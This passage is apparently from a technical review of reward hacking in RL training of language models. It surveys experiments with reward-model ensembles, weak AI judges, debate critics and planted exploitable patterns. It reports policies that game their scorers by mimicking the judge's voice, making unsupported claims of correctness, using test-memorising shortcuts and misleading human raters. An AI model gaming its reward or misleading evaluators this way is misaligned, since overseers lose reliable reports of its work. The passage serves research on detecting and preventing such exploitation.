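| Bad answer that one model overrates | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
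| Bad answer that all five overrate | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The plain mean ranks the second response above the good one, and both pessimistic scores correct this ranking. None of the three methods can detect the problem with the last response.

Coste and colleagues followed Gao's design, with a 7B gold reward model and proxies that were mostly much smaller. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. Under best-of-n, ensembles raised the final gold reward over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Neither pessimistic method led to overoptimization, even with 12,500 samples, but simply averaging the ensemble's scores did when labels were noisy.

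Overoptimization was harder to control with PPO. The pessimistic scores reduced it, but eliminated it only after the researchers added a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. The ensemble and the penalty worked well together, probably because the ensemble removed some errors, leaving fewer for the penalty to limit. Ensembles of four and five reward models gave nearly the same results, so there was little sign that a much larger one would help.

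These results may be too favorable because the labels came from a gold reward model and, apart from the random flips, had no human biases. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preferences for two of their three tasks and found that ensembles helped but didn't eliminate reward hacking. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared one.

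The 25 reward models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For the smallest size, accuracy on summaries averaged 65.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. But two reward models from different pretraining runs gave the highest score to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Reward models from the same run agreed more often, including in giving high scores to responses that models from other runs scored lower. Ensembles of reward models from different runs therefore worked better than ensembles from the same run, though both beat a single reward model. This fits the finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit preferences from pretraining.

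Some errors remained even in the more varied ensembles. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answers. Different pretraining seeds don't help when all the reward models learn the same misleading pattern from the same preference data.

The formula for selection on noise shows how much shared errors matter. Suppose the gold reward and each reward model's error have a variance of 1, and a share $\rho$ of the error's variance is common to all $k$ models. The error in their mean score then has variance

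$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}.$$

With one reward model, half of a high score reflects gold reward. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this share to 83%. If the models share half of their error variance, averaging five raises it only to 62%, and adding more models can't raise it above 67%. Pessimistic scoring can do better than averaging on errors the models don't share, but it doesn't change the shared errors.

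Combining scores from several reward models also requires a common zero. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't set one, so the lowest score isn't meaningful by itself. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centered on zero. In their tests, taking the lowest score worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation.

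Running several reward models also takes more memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) gives this as a reason to estimate uncertainty from a single model. Other researchers reduce the memory and computation an ensemble needs by sharing most of the network between its members. According to the review of this work in *UMM-RM* (2025), members with their own LoRA adapters (small sets of weights added throughout the network) resist reward hacking better than members that differ only in the final layer. Sharing more of the network saves more computation but gives the members' predictions fewer ways to differ.

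## Strong policies trained against weak scorers

The experiments above mostly kept the policy's starting ability fixed and changed the scorer or the amount of optimization. In practice, policies get stronger too, and the scorer may be an older model, a cheaper one, or a person with less knowledge of the subject than the policy.

Two accounts differ on what determines how much such a policy will exploit its scorer. On the gap account, exploitation depends on how far the policy's ability is above or below the scorer's. A stronger policy can find mistakes that a weaker one can't, and a stronger scorer can catch more of them, so exploitation gets worse as the policy overtakes the scorer. On the scorer account, exploitation depends on how many bad responses the scorer overrates to begin with, because training finds these whether the policy is weak or strong. Scorers have to improve as fast as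 the policies they train if the gap account is right, but a good scorer could serve several generations of policies if the scorer account is right.

Suppose $p$ and $s$ measure the ability of the policy and the scorer on a common scale, and the amount of exploitation is roughly

$$E = c + a\,p - b\,s.$$

On the gap account, $a = b$, so only the difference $p - s$ matters, while on the scorer account $a = 0$. An experiment that changes only the scorer measures $b$, which is positive on both accounts, so it can't distinguish them. An experiment that changes only the policy measures $a$ but can't show whether $a$ is as large as $b$. Comparing $a$ with $b$ requires an experiment that changes both the policy and the scorer.

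Comparisons are most informative when the two accounts predict different results. For example, suppose one policy has ability 1 and is trained against a scorer with ability 3, while another has ability 3 and a scorer with ability 4. The gap account predicts less exploitation in the first pair because the scorer has a bigger lead over its policy, but the scorer account predicts less in the second because that scorer is better.

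### Earlier experiments that varied the policy

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed, hand-written proxy rewards in traffic control, epidemic policy, blood glucose control and an Atari game. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger agents tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size.

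In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car joining a highway. Its reward was the average speed of all cars, although the real aim was to shorten commutes. Small networks merged the car and slowed the others slightly. Large networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. The average speed rose, but so did the average commute, because the stopped car never arrived. Greater ability didn't always do harm. When the reward in an Atari game favored long survival with little shooting, larger agents generally survived longer and also scored more points.

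These results suggest that $a$ is positive, at least for some flaws. But each reward was a fixed formula, so the experiments can't show how exploitation would have changed with a better scorer.

Language models gave a different result in Gao and colleagues' experiments on overoptimization. They optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a small reward model, then against a larger one. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, although they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. The final gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less. They suggest that, if the starting policy acts as a Bayesian prior, a larger policy may only model human demonstrations better, without searching any harder for the reward model's mistakes. They tried only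 two policy sizes, and caution that neither policy was capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

A newer experiment agrees more with Pan's. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained coding models with GRPO on an incomplete set of tests with known loopholes. They counted a program as a hack if it passed at least 80% of those tests and at most 10% of the complete set. By the end of training, hacks made up 8% of the 1.5B model's programs, 48% of the 7B model's and 65% of the 14B model's.

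Beigi and colleagues also showed each model programs that passed the training tests but failed the task, and asked whether each program was correct, whether it would pass limited tests, and how it could pass despite being wrong. The 1.5B model answered all three questions clearly for 10% of the programs, the 7B model for 62%, and the 14B model for 78%. This suggests that the larger models hacked more because they had learned what the tests failed to check. However, the 7B model appears to be a base model, since its figures match those the paper gives for one, while the 14B model was instruction-tuned. Instruction tuning raised scores on these questions in all three model families tested, so size may not explain the whole increase.

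### An experiment that varied both

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two policies against eight AI judges. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 2,000 solutions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before reinforcement learning, the smaller policy solved 33% of 200 held-out problems and the larger solved 61%. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Wang used four of them to train both policies and the other four to train one policy each, making 12 policy-judge pairs.

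Each judge received a problem and a proposed solution, but not the correct answer. It assessed whether the solution's final answer was right, and the reward was based on how strongly it favored "yes" over "no". GRPO trained the policy for 150 to 250 steps without a KL penalty.

Wang measured a judge's quality by its AUC on the policy's initial answers, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. To measure exploitation, Wang fixed an acceptance threshold at the start of training and tracked the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that scored above it:

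$$h = \frac{\text{FPR} - \text{FPR}_0}{1 - \text{FPR}_0}.$$

$\text{FPR}_0$ is the rate before training, so $h$ is 0 if the rate has not changed and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table lists all 12 combinations in order of AUC, with the average of $h$ over steps 101 to 150 and the step at which $h$ reached 0.3.

| Judge | Policy | AUC | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 (%) | Exploitation $h$ | Step when $h$ reached 0.3 | Held-out accuracy, start → step 150 (%) |
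|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16 → 47 | 0.37 | 49 | 33 → 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22 → 54 | 0.41 | 45 | 61 → 61 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27 → 86 | 0.82 | 17 | 33 → 25 |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28 → 76 | 0.67 | 23 | 33 → 30 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27 → 89 | 0.85 | 17 | 33 → 21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36 → 78 | 0.65 | 23 | 61 → 59 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45 → 91 | 0.83 | 19 | 33 → 11 |
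| OLMo 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43 → 99 | 0.99 | 13 | 33 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45 → 99 | 0.98 | 14 | 33 → 9 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55 → 99 | 0.98 | 18 | 61 → 47 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54 → 91 | 0.80 | 34 | 61 → 44 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56 → 98 | 0.97 | 17 | 61 → 43 |

Average held-out accuracy never rose more than 4 points above its starting value in any combination, though small gains remain possible. The judges' acceptance rate for the same held-out answers rose in all 11 combinations where Wang recorded it. In the worst case, the OLMo 1B judge went from accepting 62% of the small policy's answers to all of them, while the policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%.

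To test whether the judges were responsible, Wang repeated the training with the correct answer as the reward. On a larger set of 500 problems, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6) and the 0.5B policy gained 2.2 (−1.5 to 5.9). The judges therefore kept the larger policy from improving, but the smaller one might not have learned much from any reward in such a short run. The judges still caused the smaller policy's collapse, because with correct rewards it ended at 32% on the original 200 problems.

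Rising accuracy on the answers sampled during training doesn't show that a judge is teaching the policy to solve new problems. This accuracy rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations, and with the 7B Qwen judge the larger policy went from 50% to 72%. Wang examined four of the rising combinations at step 50. When the policy always chose its most likely next token, it was right about as often as before training, but its random samples now agreed more often with the answers it produced that way. Training on correct rewards had the same early effect.

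### How much the policy and the judge each matter

The most direct comparison uses the four judges that trained both policies. Replacing the 1.5B Qwen judge with the 7B one lowered $h$ from 0.98 to 0.37 for the small policy and from 0.97 to 0.41 for the large one. Replacing the small policy with the large one changed $h$ by at most 0.16, and the large policy exploited three of the four judges less. It seemed to exploit the fourth, the 7B Qwen judge, slightly more, but the difference disappeared once Wang corrected for right answers that the grading program had misread. In the notation above, $b$ is clearly positive and $a$ is close to zero or negative.

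Wang had also chosen two pairs of combinations in advance because the accounts disagreed about them. To put both models on one scale, Wang defined the judge's lead as

$$\ln\frac{\text{AUC}}{1-\text{AUC}} - \ln\frac{\text{accuracy}}{1-\text{accuracy}},$$

where the accuracy is the policy's own before training. The 3B Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the small policy, and the 7B judge had a lead of only 1.49 over the large one. On the gap account, the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. In fact $h$ reached 0.3 after 17 steps for the 3B judge and 45 for the 7B judge, and later settled at 0.82 and 0.41. The second pair also contradicted the gap account. The 1.5B judge had the larger lead over its policy, but $h$ reached 0.3 after 14 steps, compared with 23 for the 3B judge.

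Across all 12 combinations, the rank correlation between AUC and the later level of $h$ was −0.69, with a 95% interval of −0.94 to −0.14. The correlation with the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. This favors the scorer account, but 12 combinations are too few to show that the two correlations differ. The combinations also share judges and policies, so these intervals understate the true uncertainty.

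The AUC also depends partly on the policy. All four shared judges had a lower AUC on the stronger policy's answers, and for the 3B Llama judge it fell from 0.762 to 0.697. If a stronger policy's mistakes are harder to spot, the measure of judge quality already includes some of the effect that the gap account describes.

The AUC also misses some differences between judges. The 8B Llama and 7B OLMo judges had nearly equal AUCs, but $h$ settled at 0.67 for one and 0.85 for the other. According to Wang, *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026) found that policies still hacked the more accurate model-based checkers of mathematics, especially after those checkers were fine-tuned. A test on the starting policy's answers can therefore help in choosing a judge, but it doesn't show how reliable the judge will be during training.

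The mistakes the judges accepted help explain why the policy's strength mattered so little. Of 220 wrong answers they accepted, Wang found that 127 had a faulty plan, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 misread the problem. These are ordinary errors in fluent solutions, and even a weak policy makes plenty of them. The judges accepted 16% to 56% of wrong answers before training began, so GRPO had mistakes to reinforce from the first step.

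In Beigi's tests, by contrast, a model had to work out how to use the loopholes. Pan's large agents also needed precise control to carry out some of their strategies. A policy's ability may therefore matter more when a flaw takes skill to exploit, and the scorer's quality may matter more when ordinary mistakes are enough. This explanation would reconcile most of the results so far, but no single experiment has compared both kinds of flaw.

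Wang's experiment has other limits. It covers one kind of problem, and the judges gave a one-word verdict without reasoning first. Each combination had only two to four runs, and Wang chose some of the measures after seeing part of the results. Wang, the sole author, discloses that Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript, and reports having checked all the results.

The most important limitation is that almost no judge was weaker than its policy. Only the 0.6B Qwen3 judge was smaller, and it solved 58.5% of the held-out problems, nearly as many as the policy's 61%. It resisted exploitation for about as long as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, and both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the results couldn't show whether one could be exploited further than the other. The capability gap between policy and judge could still explain exploitation when the policy is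 far ahead, which is the case that matters most for overseeing very capable models.

Two other experiments also suggest that the scorer matters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* also varied the sizes of both the policy and the reward model, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters for creative writing. According to Wang, the reward model's size mattered most, even when the reward model was already much larger than the policy.

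*SeekJudge* (2026) tested three scorers with the same policy, an 8B vision-language model that learned to operate desktop applications. Over 75 training steps, each scorer's pass rate rose more than the pass rate on a rule-based check of the same attempts. The excess was 2.9 percentage points for one scorer, 4.2 for the paper's own and 25.0 for the third. The choice of scorer clearly matters in this setting, though an experiment with one policy can't rule out the gap account.

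### Adding a critic to a weak judge

If a better scorer isn't available, a team can try to help a weak one. In debate, a second model criticizes the policy's answer before the judge decides. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a policy from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the AIME mathematics competition. The judge could solve about two-thirds of them itself, and the policy started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

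Without a critic, the policy's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to sound authoritative without justification, declare problems flawed, and insert comments that imitated the judge's voice. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its answers contained such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

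In the debate version, the same model learned to play both solver and critic. The judge read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the solver's final answer was correct. The solver's reward was $r$, the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was $1-r$, apart from penalties for format and length. A wrong solution therefore earned a high reward only if the judge accepted it despite the criticism, and the critic could improve as the solver did, whereas a fixed scorer can't adapt.

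Peak accuracy on new problems was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the difference. Kenton and colleagues considered it more important that accuracy with debate then stayed near its peak, because a team without correct answers can't tell when to stop training. Some of this stability might come from slower training, since debate used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch trained the solver. The number of steps is therefore a poor basis for comparison, although slower training doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

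They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The policy exploited the weaker judge faster, both with and without a critic. Letting the solver reply to the criticism nearly restored the accuracy that debate had reached with the normal judge, although the reply had brought no benefit with that judge. Weakening the judge lowered its quality and also widened the gap between it and the policy, so the result fits both accounts.

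The critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its criticisms grew long and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored longer criticisms. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Against the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations or flaws, and the judge was easily swayed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably result in a hacked judge unless something restrains the players. They also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

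Other changes failed to help. When the judge compared two solutions instead of scoring one, the policy exploited it sooner. Requiring numbered steps lowered the peak accuracy, and a frozen critic worked no better than having no critic. A critic trained on correct labels learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn to persuade the judge of the truth. A capable critic is therefore not enough if the judge can't recognize which of the critic's points are sound.

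### When a critic improves the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) paired five strong models with weaker judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. In the baseline, called consultancy, the model that wrote an answer also argued for it. In debate, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which weights performance on right and wrong answers equally.

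| Model answering and criticizing | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes were within the noise, and a simpler prompt reduced the first gain to 7.3 points. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge treated the critic's view as evidence to summarize. Adding a critic made these judges check the answers tens of percentage points less often. With only five pairings, this explanation is more a reasonable hypothesis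 than an established rule.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting more wrong answers. In the successful pairings, the critic cut the judge's false-positive rate by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed how often the judge rejected right answers. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If each accepted answer earns a reward of 1, a right answer earns 0.5 more on average than a wrong one. Cutting false positives by 10 points lowers the average reward for a wrong answer from 0.4 to 0.3, which raises the right answer's advantage to 0.6.

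Elasky and colleagues found that one criticism gave nearly all of the benefit and that further replies added almost nothing. However, their judges only labeled finished answers, so the test involved no policy learning to fool the judges and no critic learning to win. A team could use this test to decide whether a critic is worth trying, but would still have to watch for the exploitation that Kenton and colleagues saw during training.

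### Why stronger models can show smaller gaps

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to contradict the idea that stronger models exploit weak scorers more. It gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see and repeatedly run tests of individual features. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the written specification required. The paper measured reward hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

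All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger ones, as measured by the broad multiple-choice exam MMLU, had smaller gaps. The gap grew with the size of the task. The largest gap was 21 points among tasks with fewer than 10,000 lines of reference code and 100 points among those with more than 25,000.

Unlike Wang's and Beigi's comparisons, *SpecBench* tested finished models without updating their weights. The models differed in training data and previous reinforcement learning as well as ability. Training against a scorer repeatedly reinforces whatever earns reward, whereas a loophole would add little to the score of a finished model that already passes the visible tests honestly. A more capable model could therefore look more honest on *SpecBench* than a weaker one, yet exploit the same tests more if developers trained both on them.

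The gap can also come from incompetence. Suppose a hidden test needs five features to work together, and one model gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It passes about 95% of the visible tests but only 77% of the hidden ones, a gap of 18 points. A model that gets each feature right 99% of the time has a gap of only 4 points. Neither model has gamed the tests, but Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking because a sound program would pass both sets. They did find deliberate cheating, including a supposed compiler that had memorized the test inputs, but the average gap also includes honest attempts that failed.

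Their results over time are closer to a training run, because they show the same agent under more optimization pressure. As an agent spent more steps revising its code against the visible tests, the gap didn't reliably shrink, and in several settings the worst gaps grew. That agrees with the best-of-n evidence that even a fixed policy can exploit a scorer if it makes enough attempts.

### Human raters as weak scorers

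People can be weak scorers too, especially when they have little time or can't check an answer themselves. Gao and colleagues recount an early example in which a simulated robot hand trained on human feedback learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with language models in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They gave people a few minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After RLHF, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People's false-positive rate rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had instructed the models to mislead anyone, but wrong answers earned more reward when they looked right.

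Later work found the same pattern with AI judges in place of people. According to Wang, *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found that Qwen3 models trained on judgments of their own answers passed the judge more often without becoming more accurate, and that their mistakes also fooled judges from other model families. In Wang's experiments, mistakes that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, while those that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly did. A better judge may therefore filter out the obvious mistakes and leave those that are harder for a second judge or a person to detect.

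*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) points to a similar problem. According to Wang's summary, policies easily hacked the judges that didn't reason before scoring. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the stronger, gold-standard judge, but partly by writing adversarial answers that fooled it too.

Critics might help human raters as they help AI judges. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier studies in which model-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and code. In one of those studies, larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticize but were also better critics. But the critics sometimes invented problems, so raters still had to check their claims. If raters can't do that, the criticism is one more persuasive text they have to judge, and training can make the critic more persuasive without making it more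 accurate.

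## How the starting policy's habits decide which scoring flaw is exploited

A flaw in the scorer matters in training only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. An AI judge might accept answers that contain only punctuation, for example, but this does no harm if the policy never writes one. The judges in Wang's experiments accepted ordinary mistakes, which every policy makes. Whether a stranger flaw is exploited depends much more on what the particular policy tends to write.

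Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two conditions into one number, which they call exposure. If the starting policy produces a flawed pattern at rate $\hat p$, the scorer accepts it at rate FPR, and each training step samples $N$ responses, then

$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat p\,\text{FPR}$$

is the number of rewards the pattern earns per step when training begins.

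Suppose each step samples 256 responses. The policy produces one pattern in 4% of responses and the scorer accepts it 20% of the time, so the pattern is rewarded about 2.0 times per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.20). The policy produces another pattern in only 0.3% of responses, but the scorer accepts it 90% of the time, so it is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. A test of the scorer alone would rank the second flaw as far worse, but the policy should exploit the first pattern first because it is rewarded about three times as often.

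The growth rule for REINFORCE from the section on coverage gives a reason to expect this. For a rare pattern with probability $p$, it works out to roughly

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p^2\,(\text{FPR}-q), \qquad \text{time to become common} \approx \frac{1}{p_0\,(\text{FPR}-q)},$$

where $p_0$ is the pattern's starting probability and $q$ is the share of all the policy's responses that the scorer accepts. When $q$ is small, the time is inversely proportional to exposure.

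### A test with planted patterns

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems. The only reward came from an AI judge that compared each answer with the correct one. They tracked 14 types of degenerate answer, including bare symbols, text that imitates a system message, claims of correctness without working, and an opening phrase of reasoning with nothing after it. Before training, they measured how often each of seven judges accepted each type.

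The policy wrote only 19 such answers in 174,760 responses without prompting from training, too few to spread in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore planted them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing some with degenerate ones. Each type made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every type received every dose. This kept how often the policy produced a type independent of how readily the judges accepted it.

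The 36 main runs included three controls without planted patterns. The policy counted as exploiting a type once wrong but accepted answers of that type had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the policy first exploited the type with the highest exposure. That type had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 of these runs and the highest frequency in only 2.

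These 12 runs started from three fine-tuned policies, so they are not fully independent. The false-positive rate alone was also nearly as good as exposure at the looser task of separating the types a policy exploited at some point from those it didn't, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.974. The judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.379.

That last result helps explain a puzzling finding in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. Lyu and colleagues trained policies against a checker with obvious flaws and against a more accurate, fine-tuned version of it. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate checker in all three runs and the original in only one. Fine-tuning had raised the checker's accuracy on ordinary answers from 93% to 98%, but it had also raised its acceptance of two types of degenerate answer, from 13% to 63% and from 37% to 61%.

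### Predictions made before training

Before ten more runs, Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions of which type the policy would exploit first. Four of these runs repeated an earlier one but added a rule that rejected one type, as a patch to the judge would. Exposure predicted the right type in three of these four runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. Blocking the type with the highest false-positive rate did not change which type the policy exploited first. When the rule blocked the type exploited first in the earlier run, the policy exploited another type after a delay of only 10 to 20 steps.

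In the other six runs, two types of planted example together made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning data. This addresses the objection that planted examples had filled about a quarter of the data in the earlier runs. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair of types so that the prediction based on exposure differed from the one based on either the false-positive rate or the frequency. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six runs. The table shows one run for each pair.

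| Judge | Planted type | Share of responses | Judge's acceptance rate | Exposure (rewards per step) | Exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Claim of authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | Never |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Bare symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reasoning opener | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
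| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Unsupported explanation | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | Imitation system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | Never |

Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploitation came at about step $281/\text{exposure}^{1.03}$, close to the inverse relationship that the simple theory predicts. By this formula, exploitation of the first pattern in the opening example would begin around step 134 and of the second around step 412, after a 300-step run had ended. In each of the six new runs, the first exploitation fell within the forecast range (steps 44 to 153, for example) but came earlier than the central forecast.

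### Why hard prompts made exploitation possible

Lyu and colleagues ran 12 pairs of experiments, and the two in each pair differed only in their problems. One used hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight tries, and the other used easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. In seven pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some types had exposures as high as 9.4 on the easy problems and still didn't spread.

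GRPO's comparison within groups explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, each accepted response has the advantage

$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

An accepted response has an advantage of 1.62 when two responses in its group are accepted and 0.72 when five are. At the start of training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones, so an accepted exploit counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem. Without the division by the standard deviation, it would still count about twice as much.

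Because rejections matter too, a pattern becomes more common on average only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses, which is the condition $\text{FPR} > q$ in the growth formula above. On easy problems where the judge accepts 64% of all responses, a pattern that it accepts 61% of the time becomes less common on average, regardless of how many times it is rewarded.

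The same condition limits the opening example. The pattern with a 20% acceptance rate can spread only if the scorer accepts fewer than 20% of the policy's responses overall. If it accepts 25%, training makes that pattern rarer, and only the pattern with the 90% rate can grow. Lyu and colleagues' one wrong prediction was of this kind. The judge accepted the type they expected to win 30% of the time, but it also accepted 26% of all the policy's responses, so the type had almost no advantage. They suggest an adjusted score,

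$$\hat p\,\frac{\text{FPR}-q_0}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}},$$

where $q_0$ is the judge's acceptance rate for the starting policy's responses. It raised the AUC from 0.974 to 0.993, mainly by ranking the harmless types on easy problems lower, though it got the same run wrong.

The hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. However, a separate coding experiment supports the idea that difficulty matters. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), every run without a monitor learned to hack when the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, but only 60% of those runs did when it could solve 49%. Hacking also began later on the easier problems.

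Easy tasks don't always protect against exploitation. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) trained a 1B Llama model to write short texts under stated rules while secretly rewarding one unrelated word. When the rules were nearly impossible to satisfy together, it took 38 steps for half of the responses to contain the word. It took 47 to 51 steps when the rules were trivial, and 58 to 77 when the model could still improve gradually. The secret reward was added to the reward for following the rules, so the word could raise the score of even a response that followed them perfectly. That probably explains why easy tasks didn't prevent exploitation here but did in Lyu's setup, where an exploit never earned more than a right answer.

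Difficulty also affects how often models cheat after training, when GRPO's group comparison plays no part. A shortcut still saves more work when the honest route is long. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on three puzzle games and found that most cheated more often as the games got harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never used the available exploits on standard tasks, but used them 1.8% and 1.2% of the time, respectively, on versions that took more work to solve honestly.

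### Why a later pattern can displace the first

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first exploit. Once most responses in each group use that exploit, the group's mean reward approaches the rate at which the judge accepts it. Any other pattern is then reinforced only if the judge accepts it at a higher rate.

Suppose the first pattern in the opening example has taken over. The scorer accepts it 20% of the time, so the group mean is about 0.2. The scorer accepts the second pattern 90% of the time, so that pattern's average reward is now about 0.7 above the mean. The second pattern can spread quickly if the policy still produces it.

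Lyu and colleagues saw this in the run with the bare symbol. The judge accepted the reasoning opener more often than the symbol, and by step 300 the opener had replaced it. In all six runs with a second exploit, the judge's false-positive rate was higher for the second than for the first. But in one run, the policy had stopped producing the type with the higher acceptance rate by the time it would have had the advantage, so the first exploit stayed. A rare flaw with a very high acceptance rate may therefore matter more in a long training run than its initial exposure suggests.

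### How rare a pattern has to be

The planted patterns were far more common than they would naturally be, and no policy without them exploited a judge within 300 steps. Lyu and colleagues also used only one policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, and looked only for known types of exploit. Their results show which of several available flaws a policy will exploit first, but provide less evidence about how such habits arise or about flaws that only a larger policy would find.

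Prime Intellect instead varied how common the rewarded pattern was at the start, by secretly rewarding different words in stories about a forest. A word that initially appeared in 7.8% of stories reached half of them in 11 steps, and one that appeared in 0.31% took 45. The rarest, at 0.16%, had reached 48% of stories when training stopped at step 100. Rarer words took longer to exploit, but their rarity didn't prevent exploitation. The delay grew much more slowly than the inverse of the frequency, so Lyu's timing formula clearly doesn't carry over to this setup.

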